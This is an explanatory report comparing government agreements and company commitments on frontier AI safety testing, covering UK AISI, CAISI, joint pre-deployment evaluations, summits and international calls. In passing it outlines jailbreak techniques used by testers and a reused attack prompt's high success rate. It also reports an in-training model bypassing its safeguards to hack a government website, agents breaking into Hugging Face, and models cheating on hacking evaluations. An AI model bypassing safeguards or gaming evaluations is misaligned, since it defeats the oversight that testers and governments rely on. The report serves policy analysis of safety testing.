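# International cooperation on frontier AI safety testing: two-government agreements, multilateral agreements and company commitments compared

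## Safety testing of frontier models and the agreements that cover it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Safety testing, or evaluation, means running structured trials to find out what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests) work. Governments began to work on this seriously in 2023. They worry that a model might help an amateur make a chemical weapon, break into computer networks on its own, or act against the wishes of the people running it, and they want to identify these risks before the model is released to the public.

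Most governments cannot test frontier models alone, because few countries have companies that build them and few employ people who can test them. Governments therefore rely on agreements with each other and on commitments from companies. Bilateral agreements are between two governments or their agencies, and multilateral agreements are among three or more governments. Voluntary commitments are public promises that companies are not legally required to keep. The home government usually observes and sometimes does the testing.

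### What a test consists of

The simplest test is a written exam. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the US government's testing body. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the questions are deliberately ambiguous, because the same procedure can yield a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models. They generally got about half the answers right, the best about 67%, and they usually answered even when they had recognised a question as possibly dangerous. Scale doesn't publish the questions, because a model that had seen them during training would score well for the wrong reason. Even without such exposure, a high score shows only that a model has the knowledge. Testing whether a novice could use the model to carry out the procedure in a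 laboratory is far more expensive.

An agent task gives a model a goal, a computer and some hours to work on its own. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported on its hardest agent task yet, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the model started on one machine with network access but no credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. The testers gave it only that objective. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

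UK AISI treats its findings as a minimum estimate of what the models can do, since better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could all improve the results. But the set-up also favoured the attacker. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, no human team was defending the network, a standard Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than the institute had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Such a test shows a good deal about the model but less about the danger to a real bank, and a foreign government needs more than the headline result to distinguish between them.

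To test a model's safeguards, testers leave them on and try to get past them. Specialists reword a forbidden request, wrap it in a story, split it into harmless-looking pieces or translate it into a language that the developer neglected, and they record what gets through and how much effort it took. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of nine countries and the European Union that works on testing methods, holds that safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists this as a point of consensus. For example, a model that refuses a request in English might comply in Swahili, and a team in London might miss this.

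### What a tester needs

Anyone can question a released model through its public interface, but the safeguards block the answers that would reveal a dangerous ability, and testers can find problems only after the model is already out. Testers therefore want pre-deployment access, which means access before public release, ideally to a version with its safeguards off. CAISI, the US government's testing body, has such agreements with five developers. It signed the latest three, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in May 2026, and The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* notes that they build on earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, and by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations,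 some of them on unreleased models.

The time and computing power available to testers affect the results. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and computing effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do, and weak elicitation makes a capable model look harmless. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the computing for Zero Energy cost only a few hundred dollars a run, but the test took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time the institute used it. Because a new test can take months to build, a tester who receives a model a week before launch can run only the tests that already exist.

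Sensitive knowledge is probably the hardest of these things to share. To judge a model's advice on nerve agents, someone on the testing team has to know how to make them, and governments guard that knowledge closely. The CAISI agreements therefore allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes a taskforce through which they give regular feedback. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design of Zero Energy. An institute in a small country without such agencies to help it has a harder job, even if a developer gives it the same model.

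### Why testing crosses borders

Most of the leading developers are in the United States or China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, xAI and Google are American, while DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner is Californian. A commentator in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) speaks of a "Sino-American duopoly".

The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that on 22 October 2026 governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models had uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The same article describes an OpenAI model that bypassed its safeguards and hacked an Australian government website of health statistics. That model was still in training, so a test in the weeks before release would have come too late. The UK AI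 Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) makes the general point that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also carry dangerous abilities across borders. The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. So an ability that testers find in a closed American model in spring may be available to anyone by autumn, in a form that no company can withdraw. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called in November 2026 for greater international cooperation to test new models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

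### UK AISI and CAISI

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and develops testing methods, whatever its current name. Britain founded its own in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In October 2026 the institute still described itself as a directorate of the science department, with a mission to study the capabilities and impacts of advanced AI and to develop and test ways to reduce the risks. The Straits Times reported that the government's October 2026 budget package gave it an additional £120 million.

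The institute has money but no power to demand a model. It states that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". When the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, raised the risks with AI companies at the end of November, he asked them to be transparent and offered the institute's help with evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Companies can decline to take part, and in September *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two developers would not give the institute their new models to test.

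The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the US Department of Commerce's standards and measurement agency. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after the first international AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. The Trump administration turned it into CAISI in June 2025. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, complaining at the time of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security.

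The body was renamed again in autumn 2026. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes President Trump's September order that federal agencies replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The body became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It signed its 2026 testing agreements as CAISI, which remains the more convenient name.

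Its mandate includes aims that can conflict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessments of adversaries' systems, but also guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A foreign government that negotiates shared testing with CAISI is therefore dealing with a body that is also responsible for opposing some foreign regulation of American technologies.

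CAISI is also small. According to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, it is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. The gap in testing effort may be smaller than the gap in budgets, because evaluators from other US agencies take part. It is still odd that the US, which has most of the Western developers, spends so much less on its institute.

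UK AISI and CAISI can test a model that a developer gives them, or one that is already public, as CAISI did with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. They can then report what they found to the developer and their own government. They cannot order a company to submit a model, delay its launch or withdraw it. Neither institute licenses models the way regulators license drugs, so a company does not need their permission before release.

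### The legal forms, from weakest to strongest

A joint declaration is a statement of shared views that governments issue, typically at a summit. A government that ignores one damages its reputation but faces no other penalty.

A memorandum of understanding is more specific. It sets out in writing what governments or agencies intend to do together, but it is normally not legally binding, and its verbs usually reflect this. Under the UK-US memorandum of April 2024, the two institutes "intend to perform" at least one joint testing exercise, in which institutes of different countries test the same model, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. Neither institute could have sued the other if no exercise had taken place.

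An agreement between a government and a company can go further, because it may include enforceable terms on matters such as confidentiality, but it does not necessarily oblige the company to hand over its next model. An agreement's name is also a poor guide to how binding it is. UK AISI's research partnership with Google DeepMind rests on a memorandum, while the White House Accord of September 2026, which President Trump signed with technology leaders, is voluntary and "morally binding", in the words of *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (Indian Defense News, 2026). Sometimes outsiders cannot judge the terms because they have not been published. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). *White House finalizes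 voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the starting date.

A domestic statute binds companies within a country's jurisdiction and can carry penalties. The European Union's AI Act, which works like a statute across the Union, requires developers to evaluate the most capable models they offer there. A US executive order is weaker because it chiefly directs federal agencies. The June 2026 order, for example, instructs them to prioritise the cyber defence of government systems (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

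A treaty ranks highest because it binds states to one another under international law. It generally binds a company only through the laws each state passes to implement it.

An agreement's legal force, however, is a poor guide to how much access testers get. CAISI's voluntary agreements have given government evaluators access to unreleased models. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty, but it calls for its parties to require testing where appropriate and gives no foreign institute access to any model.

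### Main arrangements, November 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Parties | What is promised on testing | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | 28 countries and the EU (Bletchley Declaration) | Developers' responsibility for safety testing; cooperation on evaluation | Joint declaration |
| Apr 2024 | UK and US | Common approach; at least one joint exercise on a public model | Memorandum, not binding |
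| May 2024 | 16 companies at launch (Seoul commitments) | Risk assessments, including before deployment | Voluntary commitment |
| Aug 2024 | EU; developers offering models there (AI Act) | Evaluation of the most capable models by their developers | Binding law |
| Aug 2024 | US AI Safety Institute with OpenAI and with Anthropic | Government testing before and after release | Voluntary agreements |
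| Sep 2024 | States that ratify (Council of Europe AI convention) | Testing before first use, where appropriate | Treaty |
| Nov 2024 | Nine countries and the EU (the Network) | Shared methods of measurement and evaluation | Cooperation, not binding |
| May 2026 | CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Testing before and after release, including in classified settings | Voluntary agreements |
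| Aug 2026 | White House and US developers | Tests of hacking ability; text undisclosed | Voluntary framework |
| Sep 2026 | US president; leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI; Elon Musk (White House Accord) | Internal monitoring and independent outside assessments | Voluntary, "morally binding" |
| Nov 2026 | UK, addressing the G20 ("Manchester Compact") | Independent expert checks on how developers manage risk | Proposal |

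## The case for agreements between two governments

The usual argument for agreements between two governments is that two partners can agree faster than a large group, trust each other with secrets and work together in more detail. The UK-US memorandum of April 2024 fits this argument. Although it is not binding, the British and American institutes had jointly tested two models before their release within nine months of its signing.

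Britain and the United States signed their AI safety partnership five months after the Bletchley summit, and only two governments had to agree on the wording. At the signing, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said that "time is of the essence" because much more capable models were about to appear (Reuters, *US, Britain announce partnership on AI safety, testing*). Two weeks later, the two countries' AI safety institutes were already aligning their methods, according to the ministerial statement *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024).

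The argument from secrecy is probably stronger. If a tester finds a way to make a model help with a pathogen, the finding is itself dangerous, and each additional government that receives it could leak it. Developers also worry about leaks of unreleased products, which would help their competitors. Britain and the US have long shared intelligence, and The Digital Insider's *UK and US sign pact to develop AI safety tests* describes their testing partnership as modelled on the one between their signals intelligence agencies, GCHQ and the National Security Agency. A larger group would include governments without that relationship, and its members would probably share less.

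Two institutes can also examine each other's work in more detail. Comparing tests properly means reading another team's code and transcripts, and every new partner takes up more of the experts' time. Donelan told Reuters that the two sides were "dividing and conquering", with each specialising in certain areas. The institutes hoped to exchange staff to draw on what the US Department of Commerce called a "collective pool of expertise".

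### The memorandum clause by clause

The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the memorandum's main clauses, some of which ask for very little.

The UK and US institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, covering methods, infrastructure and processes, and they have at least partly done so. UK AISI made its testing software, Inspect, freely available in April 2024. By December, the US institute (then US AISI, now CAISI) had adapted its hacking and machine-learning tests to run on Inspect, according to the institutes' technical report on OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Both institutes also used the same basic design for turning a model into an agent, but they kept separate sets of tests.

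The only numerical promise was to perform at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model. This was easy to keep, since anyone can test a public model without permission. The joint tests of late 2024 went beyond the promise but did not literally fulfil it, because they covered unreleased models. The same autumn, the institutes tested a public model, Llama 3.1 405B, but with Singapore and on behalf of the Network. The clearest match came in July 2026. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released that month.

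**Staff exchanges.** The institutes promised only to explore staff exchanges, so one meeting to discuss them would have met the commitment. NIST's overviews of the joint tests mention specialists from both institutes but no exchange. UK AISI announced an office in San Francisco in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. This isn't an exchange, though an office near the American developers may be more useful than placing staff in the US institute.

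**Information sharing.** The institutes intended to share information across all their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". A developer can therefore use a contract to limit who sees its model or the results. In practice, the institutes helped each other with methods and interpretation during the joint tests, and in 2025 they worked together on the security of systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST reported that this work led to concrete security improvements, which both companies described publicly, OpenAI in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). These improvements are probably the partnership's most useful known result, since they changed the products.

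**Wider cooperation.** The two governments also promised to do technical research, form similar partnerships with other countries and work on international standards for safety testing. UK AISI announced a partnership with Canada's institute within two months. The standards work is harder to assess, and in 2025 NIST still described the institutes as "working towards" best practices in measurement and standards.

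After the signing, Rishi Sunak's Conservatives lost power in Britain in July 2024, and Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden in January 2025. Both institutes have new names, and the American one has a new mandate. They still worked together in 2025 and 2026, so a loose agreement between technical bodies can apparently survive changes of government. But it did not prevent the interruption of British access to new models in 2026.

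### The joint tests of late 2024

Governments that sign a memorandum with each other still need developers to give them models to test. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with US AISI in August 2024, and NIST announced at the time that the institute would work closely with its British partner on feedback to the companies. Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI released o1 on 5 December. Before each release, the two institutes had access to the model for a limited period and gave the developer their initial findings.

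To test Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) first ran a practice set of tasks and checked the results for faults in the set-up that were holding the model back. They adjusted the prompts and the test environment, then ran the full tests. In the agent tasks, software ran each command the model proposed on an isolated virtual system and showed the model the output, repeating this until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. On the main hacking measure, the model got ten attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once, because a real user can also keep trying when success is easy to check.

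The institutes ran different tests. For hacking, US AISI used Cybench, a set of 40 public challenges from competitions where players have to find a hidden string of text. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them written privately, and graded them by the skill they require. An "apprentice" task, for example, requires one to three years of professional experience. On AI development, US AISI asked the models to improve nine machine-learning systems, while UK AISI set software engineering and general reasoning tasks. On biology, US AISI used multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, and UK AISI chose not to publish its findings. For o1, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also helped US AISI on hacking, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped it on biology.

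The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with its predecessor and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. They compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Sonnet. The scores below come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Best other" means the comparison model that did best on that test.

| Test | Sonnet | Best other | o1 | Best other |
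|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning systems (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

On hacking, Sonnet trailed the best comparison model on the American tests and led on the British ones, and o1 did the reverse. This somewhat supports having two testers, because either institute alone would have given a lopsided impression. But the differences are small. The Sonnet test had only 14 apprentice-level tasks, so 36% against 29% means five tasks against four, and NIST warned that smaller differences might fall within the margin of error. o1's lead on the American tests is a bit more informative, because o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no other model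 solved.

The biology results depended on how the tests were set up. With software for handling DNA and protein sequences, Sonnet did slightly better than human experts on questions about those sequences, but it did much worse than them on laboratory protocols and cloning. US AISI then used a new method with o1, turning some of the multiple-choice questions into open ones. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the listed answers had helped the models. Many of o1's wrong answers were very close, such as 380 instead of 379.

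The institutes tested safeguards only on Sonnet, and they performed poorly. UK AISI reused an attack prompt it had developed against the previous version, without changing it. On a public set of harmful requests, the new model complied 77.8% of the time on a single attempt and with 97.8% of the requests within five attempts. An attacker who had broken the old model could therefore break the new one with no extra work. US AISI got similar results with variants of publicly known attacks.

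In both reports, the institutes said their results do not indicate whether a model is safe to release. They had limited time and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a determined user could probably have got more out of the models. The version of o1 they received also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers changed their agent to help it recover from errors, but warned that a better version might score higher. UK AISI also said it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time it had.

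These scores are now out of date. In the July 2026 test, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a deliberately vulnerable simulated company network in one of ten attempts, after the testers gave it initial access, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The leading American models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. By December 2026, OpenAI's best models could take over the much harder Zero Energy network.

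Later work also casts doubt on how the institutes measured ability in 2024. US AISI stopped each Cybench attempt after 100 messages, even though o1 was still solving new challenges when other models had levelled off. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises a 2026 study in which raising the limit on computing effort changed the measured capability. In July 2026 the institute also reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. Testers now have to read the transcripts to know whether a success was real, so a partner who will share them is more valuable.

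### Other agreements between two governments

Most of Britain's other agreements commit the parties to less on testing than the one with the US does, at least as UK AISI describes them. The closest is the May 2026 agreement with Australia's AI Safety Institute, under which the two bodies collaborate on best practices in evaluation and share research findings. UK AISI's description covers how to test but mentions no joint tests or access to models.

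The joint statement with Germany of June 2026 is more general. The two countries will collaborate to ensure that developers build advanced AI safely and that its risks are "rigorously understood and managed". Either joint model testing or a seminar would meet this commitment. The February 2024 partnership with France is with Inria, a national research institute for digital science, and its stated purpose is safety research. The partnership with Canada dates from May 2024, shortly before Britain and South Korea hosted the Seoul summit.

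Technology deals cover much more than AI. In the US-UK "technology prosperity deal" of 2025, the two governments also set out plans for civil nuclear power and quantum computing, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. Its lawyers saw a tension for Britain between attracting investment through such partnerships and keeping to its promised approach to regulation. The governments called AI "the defining technology of our age" and spoke of "limitless opportunities", but these expressions of goodwill don't commit either government to test anything.

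Singapore has done more practical testing with Britain and the US than most of their partners have, but the three countries worked as a group. In October and November 2024, their institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and their experts met weekly. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the tests, which covered school mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in 14 languages. That autumn, Britain and the US were also testing unreleased models for hacking and biological knowledge.

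The two-country tests went deeper than the Network's, but this doesn't show that adding a third country makes testing shallower. The Network deliberately chose easy public tests because it wanted to compare methods, not to discover anything about the model. US AISI also already had its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Objections and replies

Outsiders often cannot read the terms of these agreements. The British government published a summary of the UK-US agreement, but it mentions only sharing information, while UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes an agreement to "share model access". A reader therefore can't tell whether Britain has any claim to a model that an American developer gives to the American institute.

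Supporters can reply that these agreements work partly because of secrecy, and that the institutes published two long technical reports. This is a good defence of keeping dangerous findings secret, but it applies poorly to the agreements' terms, because a clause about who may receive a model does not help anyone build a weapon.

These agreements also favour countries with something to offer. The US has the developers and Britain has a large testing staff, but a country with neither has little to bargain with. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI company Iris.ai, welcomed the memorandum in ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* but argued that such efforts must include others leading in AI, particularly in Europe.

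The two governments had an answer to this in the memorandum, which commits them to seek similar partnerships. Other countries also benefit from what the institutes publish. For example, anyone can download Inspect and test a public model with it. But the reply seems to me only partly successful, because publication doesn't give other countries unreleased models or UK AISI's private tasks, which a government most needs if it wants to know about a danger before the public does.

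The results are also hard to audit. The upgraded Sonnet was the subject of the November report and a comparison model in the December one, so its scores should roughly match. On the British apprentice-level hacking tasks, it scored 36% on 14 tasks in November and 46% on 13 tasks in December. On the American machine-learning tasks, it scored 57% in November, but no comparison model scored above 49% in December. Chance could explain much of this, since the November figure had a standard error of about seven points. The o1 report also gives two apprentice-level scores for o1, 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results. NIST's overview has 36%, so the summary is probably wrong.

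UK AISI acknowledged in the Sonnet report that its staff had not run some tasks the intended number of times and may have counted some technical faults as model failures. OpenAI gave readers even less information in its system card for o1, the document that describes the model's safety testing. It mentioned the institutes' evaluations but did not include them.

In the institutes' defence, outsiders can find these discrepancies only because the institutes published so much. The institutes also have good reason to keep some tasks private, because models could otherwise train on the answers. A partner with access to the private material can check it even though the public can't.

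But a partner has to repeat the test, and in late 2024 the two institutes mostly ran different ones. In the exercise with Singapore, all three institutes gave Llama the same school mathematics test, and their scores initially differed by more than five percentage points. They shared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how they extracted the model's answers and how long they let it reason. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the other two. Britain and the US could do the same with an unreleased model and a secret test, although the public would still have to trust them about the result.

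## The case for agreements among many governments

When two institutes keep a test secret, other governments have to trust the institutes' account of the result, even though their own citizens will use the model. People who favour agreements among many governments think this is inadequate. They argue that the risks cross borders, that lax rules in one country can undo the precautions of others, that developers want one set of requirements, and that affected countries deserve a say.

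Few people dispute that the risks cross borders. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, gave this reason for signing a joint call for mandatory testing in September 2026, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. But cross-border risks alone don't show that many governments have to agree on testing. If a handful of American companies build most of the dangerous models, thorough testing in the US would protect Singapore too. Supporters also have to argue that the US might test badly or keep the findings to itself, which is plausible because CAISI is small and has stopped publishing its research.

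The argument about lax rules is often that governments will compete by loosening their rules to attract or keep developers. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said in September that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). It's unclear how many developers would move, because they depend on data centres and staff that are hard to relocate. The argument is stronger for open-weight models, because a developer can publish one in a country that requires no tests and people everywhere can download it. Britain and the US tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together, but only after its release, and no agreement between the two could have given them earlier access.

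Some developers want common requirements. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that there should be common global norms for testing models for misuse and loss of control, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026). A company that sells in fifty countries would rather not face fifty different tests, each with its own delays. But it might also favour common requirements because it expects governments to agree only on weak ones. Developers' support is therefore some evidence that common testing would be practical, but weaker evidence that it would be strict.

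The argument that governments should have a say is about fairness, as a recent Dutch case illustrates. Members of parliament asked about reports that Anthropic had switched off its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for non-Americans in June 2026, after a US export control decision. Aerdts (2026), a state secretary, confirmed that European users had abruptly lost access because of a domestic American decision, with no European say and no right of appeal. She added that all users had lost access, not only non-Americans.

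That dispute was about using a model, but governments outside the US also depend on American decisions about testing. If a model helps someone attack a hospital in Nairobi, Kenyans are harmed, yet their government cannot require a test beforehand. This seems a good reason to give affected countries information about dangers, but a weaker reason to give each of them a veto over a release, since any one government could then block a product for everyone.

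### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments first tried to agree on frontier AI safety at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the EU. They gave developers of frontier models a particular responsibility for safety, including through testing, and agreed to cooperate on evaluation, but did not commit themselves to any specific test. The summit also led a smaller group of governments, without China, to agree with leading developers that governments should have a part in testing models before and after release. The host government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead what became the International AI Safety Report, a recurring review of the scientific evidence.

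At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to link their safety institutes, which led to the Network. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then promised to work on risk thresholds, meaning the capability levels at which a model would pose severe risks without safeguards. They wanted proposals ready for the next summit. China took part in the Seoul summit but did not sign the ministers' statement. Sixteen companies also made their own safety commitments at Seoul.

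The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no such thresholds. Katz (2025) reported in *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'* that 60 countries and organisations signed its final statement, including China and India. They called for stronger international cooperation and for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", but did not commit to any testing. The US and Britain, the two governments that had tested unreleased models together, declined to sign. Vice President JD Vance had criticised European regulation in a speech beforehand, and a spokesman for Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, said that Britain could not agree to all parts of the statement. The summit's best-known product, a foundation called Current AI, funds AI in the public interest rather than safety testing.

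The US, Britain and China signed a declaration in New Delhi in February 2026, along with more than eighty other countries and organisations. It was mostly about access to AI and its economic benefits. On testing, the signatories agreed to little more than sharing tools and good practice voluntarily.

Governments thus said the most about testing when fewer of them had to agree, which fits the case for agreements between two countries. But many of the governments that linked their institutes at Seoul had first worked together on testing at Bletchley. A large summit may be worth holding for the smaller groups that form there, even if its declaration has little substance.

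### The Network and its new name

The US hosted the institutes' first meeting as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the agreement at Seoul but are not separate members, while Kenya joined without having signed it. China and India are not members.

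Experts use the Network to compare methods, and have done so in joint tests of public models. It has no inspectors, and membership gives an institute no right of access to another member's unreleased models. This modest role also makes the Network fairly durable. The US has remained a member under President Trump, although his administration declined to sign the Paris statement.

In December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The British government attributed the new name to the Network's "evolving priorities" and the need to keep up with the technology, but did not explain why the members dropped the word "safety".

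The reason is probably political. The British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year, and the Trump administration can more easily stay in a body for measurement than one for safety. When the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, presented the change, he spoke of trust and the benefits of AI and did not mention danger.

The change of name probably matters less than it seems, because the members were already working on measurement methods. But measurement alone can't settle what to do about a dangerous model. After an institute measures how often a model succeeds at hacking, a government still has to decide what success rate is too high. The ministers at Seoul had promised to work on that question.

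### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Two months after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a short joint statement at the UN in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories on 21 September. They represented 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a total of 21 countries and the Commission on 22 September.

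The first list included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not on it (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). Only five of the Network's ten members were on it, counting the Commission president as representing the EU.

In one of their three requests, the leaders asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". This is the strongest phrase in the statement, but it is addressed to companies. A company can require testing before its own releases, but it can also change that requirement later. Only a law can make testing mandatory in the usual sense. The leaders did not promise to pass one, though those from the EU already had the AI Act.

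In the same request, the leaders asked that qualified evaluators have "sufficient access to assess risks". This is more useful to a tester than a general promise of cooperation, because evaluators given only the public version of a model for two days could reasonably object that this was not enough. But the leaders did not say who decides whether an evaluator is qualified or what counts as sufficient, so a developer could offer much less than testers want and still call it sufficient. CNA linked the request to Amodei's more specific suggestion that independent evaluators should have access like that of employees.

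The second request is for governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and "trusted evaluation". The last part addresses a weakness of two-country agreements, which offer little to a country without developers or testers. Access could mean training staff in Kenya, for example, or only sending Kenya another country's results. The difference matters because a government needs trained staff to check results rather than simply accept them.

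Finally, the leaders asked UN member states to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

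The Call for Control does not propose legal agreements like those that give the nuclear agency's inspectors access to facilities. Those inspectors can also count and weigh nuclear material, while testers have no comparably direct way to measure a model's capabilities. To convene states when a model crossed a threshold, an institution would first need a shared test for whether that had happened, and probably early access to the model, and even then it would only have the power to call a meeting.

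Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) similarly reports that the Call for Control is not binding, sets no thresholds, creates no agency and establishes no global testing regime. Governments would have to negotiate all of this later. In October, scientists also asked for an international body in a letter.

### The Paris Call

France had not signed the Call for Control. ChannelNews suggested this might be because it wanted to lead its own initiative, not because it objected in principle. Seven weeks later, on 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 participants, many of them by video, which ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

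Official pages give different lists of signatories. On 9 November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. It also listed ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four civil society groups. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the governments and left out one company, Sakana AI.

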